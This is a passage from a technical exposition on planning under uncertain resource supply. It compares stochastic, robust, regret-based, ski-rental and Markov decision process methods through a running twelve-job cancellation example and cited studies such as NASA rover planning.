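Persistence also determines how long a planner should hold a job. Suppose the two extra units in the twelve-job example are available on 60% of mornings, and a held job can run on either of the next two mornings. If mornings are independent and the units are missing on the first, the planner should hold both jobs for another night, because the chance of running them is still well above the threshold of 0.15. The plan is then worth 1,090 + 0.4 × 90 = 1,126. But the same 60% could come from a machine that breaks rarely and takes a long time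 to repair, so that if the units are missing one morning, the chance of having them the next is only 0.1. In that case the planner should cancel the jobs after the first morning without the units, and the plan is worth 1,090. To tell these cases apart, the planner needs to know how often the units returned the day after they were missing, as well as how often they were available overall.

### What later revisions are worth

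A two-stage model can cover many periods, but it fixes all the main commitments at the start and leaves only day-to-day allocation for later. In a multistage model, the planner can revise its commitments at every point on the tree. A multistage plan can never be worse than a two-stage plan, since the planner may always choose to revise nothing. *The value of multi-stage stochastic programming in capacity planning under uncertainty* (Huang and Ahmed, 2005) measures the difference for a semiconductor factory that buys tools as demand develops.

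For a simplified version of the problem, in which the planner must meet all demand and the price of capacity barely changes, Huang and Ahmed show that the saving is roughly

price of one unit × (highest possible peak demand − average peak demand).

A planner that fixes its purchases at the start has to buy enough for the worst path on the tree, while one that can adapt buys only what the actual path requires. If peak demand is equally likely to be 10 or 20 units, the fixed planner buys 20 units and the adaptive one buys 15 on average.

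Their experiments used data for 306 types of tool and 40 products, seven of which had uncertain demand. Multistage planning cut the total cost, in some cases by 70% or more, and the saving grew with the number of stages and the variability of demand. The test conditions favored multistage planning, because the standard deviation of demand was at least half its starting level and the planner could not resell tools it did not need.

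Yu and Shen (2024), in *On the Value of Risk-Averse Multistage Stochastic Programming in Capacity Planning*, found smaller savings in a five-year plan for electric-car chargers across the United States. Multistage planning saved 5.2% when the mean and spread of demand stayed constant, and 18.6% when both grew. Tests on made-up networks showed much larger savings when one period's demand affected what could follow than when periods were independent, which agrees with the genomics exercise. The savings shrank as the planner gave more weight to bad outcomes, because a very cautious planner builds for high demand on every path and so has less to revise.

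The charger plans differ mostly in their later years. When demand and its spread both grow, the two-stage plan installs 149,528 chargers in the first year and the multistage plan installs 149,470. By the fifth year, the two-stage plan adds 6.5 million and the multistage plan adds 3.8 million on average. A planner could probably get much of the saving by solving the two-stage model, which takes less computation, then carrying out only the first year of the plan and solving the model again a year later.

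Both studies vary demand and let the planner buy capacity, whereas a planner with scarce supply often has a fixed list of jobs and an uncertain limit on resources. The principle still applies, because a shortage depends on the gap between demand and capacity, but the percentages may not. Some models include both uncertainties. *Coordinating strategic capacity planning in the semiconductor industry* (2003), based on work with a large American manufacturer, treats factory capacity as a main source of uncertainty alongside demand.

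### Chance constraints

Some planners have to make promises before they know their supply. A chance constraint limits how often they may break them. In the form given by *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), the planner picks the best plan whose constraint holds with probability at least 1 − ε. For a supply limit, this means

P(Ax ≤ b(ξ)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the share of occasions on which the plan may exceed the supply. With a single resource, the planner simply replaces the uncertain limit with a low one that supply will reach or exceed with the required probability. With several resources it must decide whether the guarantee applies to each limit or to all of them together. Ten independent limits that each hold 95% of the time all hold at once only 60% of the time.

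Suppose the twelve-job planner must tell its customers tonight which jobs will run tomorrow, with a target of being right 95% of the time. It can promise ten jobs, whereas promising all twelve would carry a 40% chance of failure.

This rule is sensible for deciding which jobs to promise but poor for deciding which to cancel. A planner that cancelled every job it could not promise would drop two tonight and lose the 90 that waiting is worth. The constraint includes neither the cost of holding a job nor the value of finishing one, so the answer would be the same if holding a job cost 1 or 80, or if a finished job were worth 1,000. It also leaves out what the planner can do in the morning. Brunel University's notes on stochastic programming treat chance constraints and recourse as separate types of problem. A planner can use both by promising ten jobs and telling the other two customers that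 they will hear in the morning.

### Solving again every period

Most planners do something simpler. They plan as though the future were known, carry out the first step, observe what happens, and plan again. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) describes this procedure, which is also called model predictive control. According to *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (2022), the version that uses a single forecast is the most widely used approach in practice, although specialists in stochastic optimisation tend to dismiss it.

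Replanning with an updated average often works very well. *Stochastic Programming for Dynamic Temperature Control of Refrigerated Road Transport* (2025) uses it as a benchmark for that reason, and explains that repeated planning lets the planner revise poor decisions. In the genomics exercise, a planner that updated its average after each stage would send every job to the right centre and pay $73.61, the same as the full stochastic plan. Its forecast for the next stage would be 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 0.56, and it would never have to undo anything.

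Replanning does not help in the twelve-job example, because the planner cannot restore a job in the morning that it cancelled the night before. It still earns 1,000 if it starts from the fixed limit and 1,045 if it starts from average supply.

*A rolling horizon heuristic approach for a multi-stage stochastic waste collection problem* (2024) separates these cases by measuring the loss from following the average-value plan up to a given stage and optimising everything after that. For the genomics jobs, the loss is zero if the planner follows the average plan for one stage, $2.88 for two and $10.01 for three, so a planner that replans after the first stage loses nothing. For the twelve jobs, the entire loss of 45 comes from the first step. A planner should estimate the loss from its first step alone before relying on repeated planning.

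A planner can instead solve a two-stage model every period, which takes account of the spread of supply as well as its average. In the twelve-job example this gives the right answer of 1,090. However, many two-stage models assume that the planner will learn the entire future after the first step, which can make waiting look too attractive. In the earlier case, news of the delivery comes only after the fifth night, and the planner should cancel at once. Under a two-stage model that assumes the news will come tomorrow, holding the jobs tonight costs 30. If the news is good, which has a probability of 0.6, the planner pays another 120 for the remaining nights and earns 200. The expected gain is −30 + 0.6 × 80 = 18, so the planner holds the jobs. Each following evening it repeats the calculation with one night fewer to pay for, and holds them again. After five nights it has an expected total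 of 970, which is 30 less than if it had cancelled at the start.

Planning only one step ahead can also miss harm that the first step causes later. *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (2023) notes that a two-stage model leaves out the effects of its first decisions on a third stage, where in some scenarios the planner may have no good way to continue, or no way at all.

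A hurricane relief agency can send supplies too early or too late. *Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Methods for Adaptive Disaster Relief Logistics Planning* (Siddig and Song, 2022) models an agency that moves supplies towards the coast as forecasts of a storm improve. Supplies sent early may go to the wrong place. But transport becomes more expensive as the storm approaches, and an agency that waits for a clear forecast may have too little time left to deliver anything. The multistage model lets the agency send some supplies now and redirect them later. It also covers storms whose time of landfall is uncertain, which corresponds to a delivery with an uncertain lead time.

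### Large trees and wrong probabilities

Full scenario trees grow too quickly for most planners. If supply can be low, normal or high each day, two weeks produce 3¹⁴ scenarios, or about 4.8 million. In one of Yu and Shen's tests with three stages, the solver took four seconds when each point in the tree had two branches. With three branches, it reached the one-hour limit, although by then its answer was within 0.02% of the best possible.

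Adding resources can make planning as difficult as adding days does. In *Toward breaking the curse of dimensionality*, Halman and Nannicini (2018) give a method for managing a single resource over time. It gets as close to the best plan as the user wants in a reasonable amount of computing time. They also prove that no such method exists for two resources in a similar model where the planner can only look up costs one point at a time. Their method requires supply and demand to be independent from one period to the next, and so does a common algorithm for long multistage problems that Yu and Shen discuss. A planner whose supply tends to stay high or low from one period to the next has the most to gain from a multistage plan, but it can't use either method without changing the model.

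Planners keep trees manageable mainly by considering fewer futures or a shorter period. In sample average approximation, which JuMP's *Two-stage stochastic programs* demonstrates, the planner draws random scenarios and treats them as the full set of possibilities. A small sample can miss an important scenario. If a delivery has a probability of 0.2, a planner should hold the two jobs, but five random scenarios will contain no delivery 33% of the time, and the planner will then cancel them. Scenarios that cover several periods should also reflect how conditions tend to persist from one period to the next. *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) does this by generating supply limits from a Markov chain whose states are high, medium and low damage to the relief network.

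A shorter horizon reduces the number of stages, but it must extend past the next important delivery. If the units come after three nights, holding the jobs is worth 1,030, as in the first version of the example. A planner that looks only two nights ahead counts the cost of holding them but not the benefit of the delivery, so it cancels them. *Rolling Horizon Policies* describes a compromise that keeps the tree detailed for the near future and merges the later stages.

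An approximate solution to the full problem is often good enough. Huang and Ahmed's method took at most two minutes and came within 15% of the lowest possible cost, and within a few per cent on the harder cases with highly variable demand. Multistage planning saved the most in those harder cases, so even an approximate multistage plan could cost far less than the best two-stage plan.

All these methods take the probabilities as given. Gamma-Opt warns that both value measures depend on the scenarios used to calculate them, and recommends testing a plan on a different set of scenarios. The figure of 45 in the twelve-job example is based on a true probability of 0.6. If the true probability is 0.1, the recourse plan earns 990, the average-supply plan 995 and the fixed-limit plan 1,000, which reverses the plans' ranking.

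However, the two kinds of error lead to different losses. A planner that holds both jobs when it should have cancelled loses at most the holding cost of 30. One that cancels when it should have held loses 90 if the true probability is 0.6 and 170 if the delivery was certain. Overestimating the chance of new supply is therefore safer than underestimating it when the holding cost is low compared with the value of a job.

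Sharma and Lau tested how much wrong probabilities would affect their energy plan. In eight versions of the network, they tried probabilities from 0.15 to 0.40 for two shipping routes closing at the same time. Expected costs changed, but the original plan remained the best in all 168 cases. Changing the costs of links and storage changed the best plan in some cases, but keeping the original plan led to a loss of at most 1.2%.

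The plan was more sensitive to whether the planner's own commitments affected the probabilities. Ignoring this effect raised costs by 0.67% at the strength Sharma and Lau assumed, and by 6.45% at the greatest strength their model allowed. They chose the assumed strength by judgement, and a planner with few past disruptions to learn from would have to do the same.

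## Planning without reliable probabilities

Robust optimisation does not require probabilities. The planner lists the supply levels it considers possible, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across that set.

### Robust plans and the lowest limit

Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, set out the assumptions behind the basic method. The planner makes every decision before it learns the true values. It may not break any constraint as long as those values lie inside the set, and it accepts no responsibility for values outside it. With uncertain supply, the problem is to maximise

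c·x subject to Ax ≤ b for every b in U,

where U is the uncertainty set. A plan that fits every possible limit is simply one that fits the lowest, so the planner can replace each limit with its lowest value and solve an ordinary linear program.

This makes the method a poor guide to cancelling jobs. Take the version of the twelve-job example in which capacity either rises from 10 to 12, with probability 0.6, or falls to 8. A static robust plan, which fixes every decision tonight, treats 8 units as the limit, keeps eight jobs and earns 800 whatever happens. A planner that also uses a single limit, but sets it at today's 10 units, keeps ten jobs, drops two in the morning if capacity has fallen, and earns 920 on average. Its worst result is also 800, so the robust plan earns 120 less on average without improving the worst case.

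Adding higher supply levels to the set doesn't help. The robust planner would still keep eight jobs if the delivery might bring 50 units, even though the decision to cancel should depend on the chance of higher supply.

Static robust plans are better suited to promises that a planner must not break. Ordinary plans can be fragile. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2017) cites a study of 90 standard test problems, in 27 of which the ordinary solution badly violated at least one constraint when the data could be off by just 1%.

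### Why a budget of uncertainty may not help

In 2004 Bertsimas and Sim proposed a way to make robust plans less cautious. The planner sets a budget of uncertainty, which limits how far the uncertain numbers can move in total from their expected values. This works well when one constraint contains many uncertain numbers. If each of twelve jobs might need more than one unit, a budget of three protects the plan against any three jobs overrunning, instead of all twelve.

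Each supply limit usually appears in its own constraint. Suppose memory, processors and network links might each fall short, and the planner sets a budget of one because it expects at most one shortage. Each constraint must still hold when its own resource falls short, so a plan that satisfies all three constraints allows for all three shortages at once, which the budget was meant to rule out. Roos and den Hertog conclude that such a budget has no effect in robust optimisation. A budget below one does have an effect, but the planner could get the same effect by narrowing each range.

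Roos and den Hertog suggest limiting the expected total shortfall across all constraints instead. For some test problems, allowing for errors of 1% made the standard robust plan over 4% more expensive. Their method prevented more than half of the possible shortfall for an extra cost of 0.1%. The method suits a planner that can tolerate a small shortage, but not one for which any shortage is a disaster.

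### Decisions that can adjust

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, brought recourse into robust optimisation. Tomorrow's decisions become a function y(b) of the supply b that the planner observes. In the notation of the two-stage model, the planner maximises

the lowest value over U of c·x + q·y(b), subject to Wy(b) ≤ b − Tx for every b in U,

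along with any constraints on x alone. The only change from the stochastic version is that the worst case replaces the average.

Suppose a service has two sites with 10 units each, and either site, but not both, may lose 2 units tonight. A static plan assigns jobs to sites now, so it can place only 8 at each, or 16 in total. An adjustable plan can accept 18 jobs because it waits until morning to assign them. The budget of one failure lets the adjustable plan accept two more jobs than it could if both sites might fail, but it has no effect on the static plan.

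If both sites could lose units on the same night, each plan could guarantee only 16 jobs. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) discusses the general result that, in linear problems where each constraint's uncertain values vary independently of the others', adjusting the plan does not improve the worst case, though it can when the values are linked. In the paper's example, two stores might each need up to one unit of goods but never more than 1.5 units between them. A static plan costs 600 because it prepares for two full units, while an adjustable plan costs 450.

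An adjustable plan can do better in a typical case even when the guarantee is the same. In the single-site case where capacity might fall to 8, keeping eight jobs and keeping ten both guarantee 800, so a planner that considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer ten. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis, in which the planner solves the problem again, maximising the result for a typical case while requiring the worst case to be no worse than before. With 10 units as the typical case, it keeps ten jobs.

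Finding the best function y(b) is usually too hard, so planners often restrict it to an affine rule, which is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each uncertain value. With capacity between 10 and 12 and both extra jobs held, the rule "run b − 10 of them" is affine and also the best possible. If capacity could reach 15, the best rule would rise to two jobs at 12 units and stay there, but an affine rule cannot level off. It must give zero at 10 units and no more than two at 15, so it runs at most 0.8 of a job at 12. Jobs also come in whole numbers, and Gorissen and colleagues propose a separate method for whole-number decisions.

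In this case the planner can avoid the first problem by treating any capacity above 12 as 12, since it has no use for more. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019) set a similar limit for uncertain wind power in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*. Their worst case is too much wind, because the operator pays a penalty for shutting turbines down. Allowing for more wind than the grid can absorb raises the predicted cost without changing the plan, so they protect only against wind levels that can change it.

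Opinions of affine rules vary with the problem. Gorissen and colleagues report that they are optimal or nearly so in many practical cases, such as managing stocks, whereas *A Copositive Approach for Two-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization with Uncertain Right-Hand Sides* (2016) calls them "generally suboptimal". For one class of problems with uncertain right-hand sides, El Housni (2018) shows in *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets* that their cost is at most of order log n / log log n times that of the best adjustable plan, a factor that grows very slowly with the problem size n.

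### Worst case or regret

With adjustable plans, a planner can consider waiting but may still decide against it. The table shows the original example, where capacity stays at 10 or rises to 12. Regret here is how much less a plan earned than the best plan in hindsight would have.

| Plan tonight | Units arrive | Units do not arrive | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel both jobs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 170 |
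| Hold one job | 1,085 | 985 | 985 | 85 |
| Hold both jobs | 1,170 | 970 | 970 | 30 |

A planner that maximises its worst result cancels both jobs, because in the worst case the units never come. It would do so even if holding the jobs cost a penny and finishing them were worth a million. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage called this criterion "ultrapessimistic". A long record of reliable deliveries doesn't affect the choice unless the planner removes non-delivery from the outcomes it considers. But the criterion makes sense for a planner that must earn at least 1,000 to pay a fixed bill.

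Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, the planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that means holding both jobs. If holding a job costs h, the largest regret per job is h for holding and 100 − h for cancelling, so the planner holds whenever h is below 50. It would do the same if it believed the delivery had an even chance of arriving. At a holding cost of 15, that is a safe assumption because holding is right for any probability above 0.15. But if the cost is 40 and the true probability is 0.1, the planner holds and loses an average of 60 across the two jobs.

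The case for using regret is that it leaves out costs the planner cannot influence. Sanabria (2026), in *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster*, compares two plans for positioning vehicles. Plan A costs 2 in one state of the world and 1 in the other, while plan B costs 1 and 101. A worst-case planner picks A. If a storm adds 1,000 to both plans' costs in the first state, the worst cases become 1,002 and 1,001, and the planner switches to B, which costs 1 less than A in the storm but 100 more in the other state. The storm doesn't change the regrets, so a planner using regret keeps A.

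The same thing can happen with the twelve jobs. Suppose the planner must pay a bill of 100 if the units arrive, whether or not it has held any jobs. The worst result is then 900 for cancelling and 970 for holding, so the worst-case planner switches to holding the jobs, even though its choice doesn't affect whether it pays the bill.

However, the result of minimax regret can depend on plans that the planner does not choose. With a third option, worth 900 if the units arrive and 1,180 if they do not, the largest regret is 210 for holding both jobs, 180 for cancelling them and 270 for the new option. The planner therefore switches from holding to cancelling, although it would not choose the new option. Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds such violations very common with minimax regret.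 *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that they are not sufficient reason to reject the criterion, because a planner can generally find a minimax-regret plan that no other plan beats in every scenario. A planner should settle which options are realistic before it compares regrets, since adding a far-fetched one can change its decision.

### A range of probabilities

Planners often know something about the chance of a delivery without knowing it exactly. Distributionally robust optimisation uses an ambiguity set, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines as a family of probability distributions. The planner calculates each plan's expected value under the least favourable distribution in the family and picks the plan with the highest result.

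In the twelve-job example, waiting breaks even at an arrival probability of 0.15, so this planner waits only if the lowest probability in its set of credible values is at least 0.15. Its plan is the stochastic plan if the set contains just one probability, and the worst-case plan if the set contains every probability from zero to one.

A few records can be enough to justify waiting. Suppose the planner's range is a 95% confidence interval calculated by Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions. If the units came on one of the last two nights, the range is about 0.09 to 0.91, and the planner cancels. If they came on three of the last five, it is about 0.23 to 0.88, and the planner waits. The 95% level is a choice, and a more cautious planner would set it higher and need more records. The interval also assumes that the nights are independent and that tonight resembles the nights on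 record.

Sanabria combines regret with a range of probabilities, comparing each plan with the best plan for a planner that knows the true probability but not the outcome. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.6, the largest expected regret is 10 for holding both jobs and 90 for cancelling them, so the planner holds. A planner that compared only the lowest expected values would cancel, because the lowest is 1,000 for cancelling and 990 for holding.

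### Tests with uncertain capacity

Airports are a useful test because their capacity changes with the weather and traffic managers must decide early which flights to keep on the ground. Wu, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 2019 data to forecast capacity at 30 large American airports, then compared plans based on its forecasts (*Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, 2025). The distributionally robust plan did up to 15.6% better than the stochastic plan when actual capacity followed a different distribution from the forecast.

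Planners had good reason to be cautious, because forecast ranges that should have contained the true capacity 90% of the time did so only 45% to 75% of the time at most airports. But Wu and colleagues simulated forecasting errors by reducing capacity, which favours a cautious plan. A planner deciding whether to cancel also needs to know how a method performs when capacity turns out higher than forecast.

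Their data also show how easily a planner can underestimate its supply. Airports record only the flights they handled, which may be fewer than they could have handled. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated capacity only from periods when an airport seemed to be at its limit, about a quarter of the total. A computing service that estimated its capacity from past use would likewise underestimate it on quiet nights, when demand is below capacity.

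*A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion* (2026) tests plans for an electricity network on 1,000 simulated sets of power-line failures. The robust plan's costs varied less than those of a plan that ignored failures or one that added a standard reserve margin. The study shows the benefit of preparing for failures, but it did not include a stochastic plan, so it does not show whether a planner does better by ignoring the probabilities of those failures.

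Sanabria used records from New York's emergency services to compare regret-based plans with plans based on the average of past data. For Hurricane Ida, the regret-based plan moved units towards the boroughs where the storm created the most work, and it cost less. The result covers only one storm, but it was one for which data from ordinary days were a poor guide.

### Waiting with no deadline

So far the planner has known when it would hear about the delivery, but often it knows only that the units may come some day. Computer scientists study this as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis each day or buy them once, without knowing how many days the season will last. The planner's choice between holding jobs and cancelling them is like the skier's choice between renting and buying.

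Suppose holding both jobs costs 30 a night and cancelling them loses 200. If the units arrive after T nights, the best choice in hindsight costs the smaller of 30T and 200. The planner can hold the jobs until the total holding cost equals the loss from cancelling, then cancel them. If the units arrive before then, it pays no more than the best choice. Otherwise, it pays at most 200 for holding and 200 for cancelling, twice the best cost.

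If waiting time is counted in whole nights, the planner should cancel after six. The table shows the worst case for several stopping points. For the ratio, the worst case is always that the units arrive one night after the planner cancels.

| Nights held before cancelling | Total cost if it cancels | Worst ratio to best cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.7 | 170 |
| 3 | 290 | 2.4 | 170 |
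| 5 | 350 | 1.94 | 170 |
| 6 | 380 | 1.90 | 180 |
| 7 | 410 | 2.05 | 210 |

Minimax regret, which favoured waiting when the news was due in the morning, gives almost no guidance here because the largest regret is 170 whether the planner cancels at once or after any number of nights up to five. The ratio favours six nights because it gives a regret of 170 more weight when the best choice would have cost 30 than when it would have cost 180. That weighting may not suit a planner that cares about total losses.

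*Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that no fixed stopping point can guarantee a factor below 2 in general, and that choosing the stopping point at random can reduce the expected factor to about 1.58. A later section covers similar guarantees for budgets that refill.

The planner has to remember what it has already spent, which conflicts with the usual advice to ignore past costs. If it restarted the calculation each evening, it would always find that it could afford six more nights, and it would never cancel. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) addresses the wider problem by giving axioms for a form of minimax regret under which later choices agree with the original plan.

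A planner that knows more can also do better than the guaranteed plan of cancelling after six nights. If the units have the same known chance of arriving each night, the planner should hold the jobs indefinitely when that chance is above 0.15 and cancel at once when it is below. Cancelling after six nights only limits the loss for a planner that cannot tell which case it is in.

Forecasts can improve the rule without removing the guarantee. In one version, based on a 2018 paper by Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, the planner cancels early if the forecast predicts a long wait and late if it predicts a short one. For example, it might cancel once holding has cost 100 in the first case and 400 in the second, which in whole nights means after three or thirteen. If the forecast is right, the planner pays at most 1.5 times the best cost, and if it is wrong, at most three times. Moving both limits closer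 to 200 would reduce both the damage from a bad forecast and the benefit of a good one.

A forecast can also give a probability for each possible arrival date. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) studies how to use such a forecast when the planner does not trust its source. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) considers forecasts whose accuracy the planner does not know.

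*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports simulations in which forecast-based rules beat the classic rule. Buying skis cost the same as renting them for 100 days, and the season was equally likely to last any number of days from 1 to 1,000. This test was easy for the new rules to win because nine seasons in ten lasted longer than 100 days. Even a skier with no forecast, who knew only the range of season lengths, could have beaten the classic rule on average by buying skis on the first day.

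## Deciding step by step as supply becomes known

Every night without a delivery is evidence about whether the units will ever come. The ski-rental rule doesn't use this evidence because it works without probabilities. A planner that has probabilities can revise them each night and decide again. The standard model for such repeated choices is the Markov decision process.

In this model the planner observes a state s, takes an action a, earns a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy names an action for every state and time, and the best policy solves Bellman's equation,

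V_t(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)],

where V_t(s) is the most the planner can expect to earn from time t onwards. The planner starts from the last step, where it has no future to consider, and works backwards. A scenario tree keeps a separate point for every possible history, but a Markov decision process merges all histories that lead to the same state. This saves a great deal of computation, provided the state includes everything that matters for later decisions.

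### Limits on average use and limits in the state

Bellman's equation has no supply limit in it, and there are two common ways to add one. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action uses some of the resource, and the policy must keep its expected total use within a bound. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, describe how to solve this by linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the planner takes action a in state s, and u(s, a) the amount of resource this uses each time. The planner maximises

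Σ R(s, a) x(s, a) subject to Σ u(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ b,

along with constraints that tie the number of visits to each state to the moves that lead there. A computer can solve such a program quickly even when it is large. The best policy may involve chance, so that in some states the planner picks between two actions at random and its average use comes out exactly at the limit.

The other way is to include the remaining supply in the state. The policy can then specify different actions for a full battery and a nearly empty one.

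Suppose a rover has 10 units of charge. A drive uses 4 or 8 units with equal probability, and drilling afterward uses 4. Together they use 10 units on average, so a limit of 10 on expected use allows both. But half the time they need 12 units, and the battery runs out. If the planner includes the remaining charge in its state, the rover can drive, check the battery, and drill only if the drive used 4 units. It then drills half the time and never runs out, whereas a plan for the worst case would never drill.

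*Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues) points out that policies that respect a limit on average offer no guarantee about how often they break it. The survey *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes soft limits, which need to hold only on average, from hard limits, which must always hold. An advertiser that runs many campaigns can treat each budget as soft, because overspending on one tends to cancel underspending on another. A power grid that blacks out when demand exceeds capacity needs a hard limit. Planners can handle soft limits efficiently, but the survey found no efficient general method for hard ones.

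### Power and time on Mars

Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues (2014) chose the second approach for NASA's planetary rovers in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains*. They accept that a limit on expected use is adequate if consumption is predictable or the planner can't observe it. But a rover's consumption is unpredictable because it depends on the terrain, and the rover can observe it by reading its own battery and clock.

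Their model therefore records the remaining time and energy, the rover's situation, and the goals it has already achieved. Scientists may request more observations than the rover can make, so the rover decides which to attempt as it learns how much time and energy each step has used. Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers on Mars at the time, instead followed a fixed sequence of commands towards a single goal. If an action went wrong, the rover stopped and waited for instructions.

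Bresina and colleagues solved their small rover example by dividing time into 420 steps and energy into 200. That produced about 2.7 million states for a handful of actions, whereas a real day's plan has around a hundred actions.

The rover should sometimes switch plans at the start, rather than begin the main plan and decide later as in the earlier account of this example. If it starts at 13:45 with 11 amp-hours of energy, it should skip the main target and instead take a panorama, use software to find rocks in it and photograph their spectra. This alternative is worth 55 on average, compared with 32 for the main plan. If the rover approached the main target first, it would rarely have time left for the alternative. Bresina and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier telescope scheduler, which added backup plans at the points where the main plan was most likely to fail. By the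 time a rover reaches such a point, it may have too little time or power to use a backup.

Both rover methods assume that resources only run down. Meuleau and colleagues assume that every action uses at least some minimum amount, which guarantees that the plan ends. Their search also saves work by skipping any state the rover lacks the charge to reach. Bresina and colleagues make a single backward pass through the resource levels, and they warn that this calculation fails completely if a resource can increase. A planner with fixed time steps can avoid this problem by working backwards through time instead, because the time remaining never increases. It then needs a model of how supply rises as well as how it falls.

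A planner may also be able to choose actions that lead to new supply. Wu and Durfee (2014), in *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments*, model an agent that can exchange its equipment only in certain states, such as a rover that returns to a toolbox to swap a camera for a gripper. An action that earns no reward itself can be worth taking because it leads to such a state.

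### When shared capacity is random

The rover starts with a known amount of energy, but for a group of electric heaters that run on wind power, the amount available in an hour is unknown. In *Preallocation and Planning Under Stochastic Resource Constraints*, de Nijs, Spaan and de Weerdt model such a shared limit as a Markov chain whose moves between supply levels don't depend on what the heaters do. They add the current level to each heater's state. If all the heaters can read the same wind sensor, they can follow coordinated policies without exchanging messages.

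With several supply levels, a limit on average use must hold separately at each one. For a level L that occurs with probability P(L), the constraint is

expected use while supply is at L ≤ P(L) × L.

In the twelve-job example, mornings with a delivery can contribute at most 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 units to the planner's average use, and mornings without one at most 0.4 × 10 = 4. The planner therefore runs twelve jobs when the delivery has come and ten when it has not. A single limit at the average supply of 11.2 units would also allow it to ignore the delivery and start eleven jobs on four mornings in five and twelve on the fifth. That would be too many jobs on every morning without a delivery and too few on most mornings with one.

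In simulations of a rescue game and home heating, De Nijs and colleagues found that planning on the full range of possible supply gave better results and exceeded the limit less often than planning on the average, but took longer to compute. The heating test favoured this approach because supply was sufficient on average but often far from that average, and the planner knew the true Markov chain. When the heaters could also coordinate and replan during the nine simulated days, they exceeded the limit less often. Planning on the full range still helped when they did this every three hours, so frequent replanning did not make up for using only the average.

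### A delivery that may not exist

A planner can usually see its current supply, but not always the facts that determine its future supply. Suppose the twelve-job planner has ordered two more units and isn't sure that the supplier registered the order. The probability that it did is 0.9, in which case the units have a 0.6 chance of arriving each night until they come. Otherwise they will never arrive. The planner can see only whether the units are there in the morning.

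The planner's belief is its current probability that the delivery exists. If the belief is b and the next night is empty, Bayes' rule changes it to

0.4b / (1 − 0.6b).

One empty night lowers the belief that the delivery exists from 0.9 to 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78. The numerator is the probability that the delivery exists but did not come that night, and the denominator is the total probability of an empty night, whether or not the delivery exists. Holding both jobs still costs 30 a night, and finishing them is still worth 200.

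| Empty nights so far | Belief that the delivery exists | Chance it comes next night | Gain from holding one more night | Gain from the best plan | Value of a call to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 78 | 120 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 64 | 90 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 41 | 50 | 39 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 14 | 14 | 41 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −8 | 0 | 28 |

Both gains are relative to cancelling at once. The planner holds the jobs as long as the next night's chance is above the usual threshold of 0.15, so it cancels after four empty nights. It receives the units 88% of the time and holds the jobs for an average of 1.9 nights.

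The last column shows the most the planner should pay for a call that settles whether the delivery exists. If the delivery exists, the planner should hold the jobs until the units come, which is worth 150 on average (200 minus an average of 50 in holding costs). Like the forecast in the one-night example, the call is worth most when holding and cancelling are close in value, which here is after three empty nights. After four empty nights, the planner should still pay up to 28 for the call before it cancels.

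### Why looking one night ahead is enough

Choosing when to give up is an optimal stopping problem. Here the planner only has to check whether one more night is worthwhile, whereas in general it would have to compare every possible number of further nights.

To prove this, let p₁ be the chance that the units come on the next night, p₂ the chance that they come the night after if the next is empty, and so on. These chances keep falling because each is 0.6 times the current belief b, and after an empty night the belief becomes 0.4b/(1 − 0.6b), which is less than b whenever b is below 1.

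If 200p₁ is more than 30, holding for one night and then cancelling beats cancelling now, so cancelling now cannot be best. If 200p₁ is 30 or less, consider any plan that holds for longer. While it waits, the planner sees nothing but empty nights, so every plan amounts to a maximum number of nights. Its expected gain is the sum, over those nights, of

(probability that the planner is still waiting on night k) × (200p_k − 30).

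Since the chances fall, no term in the sum is above zero. No plan can therefore beat cancelling now, and the planner should cancel.

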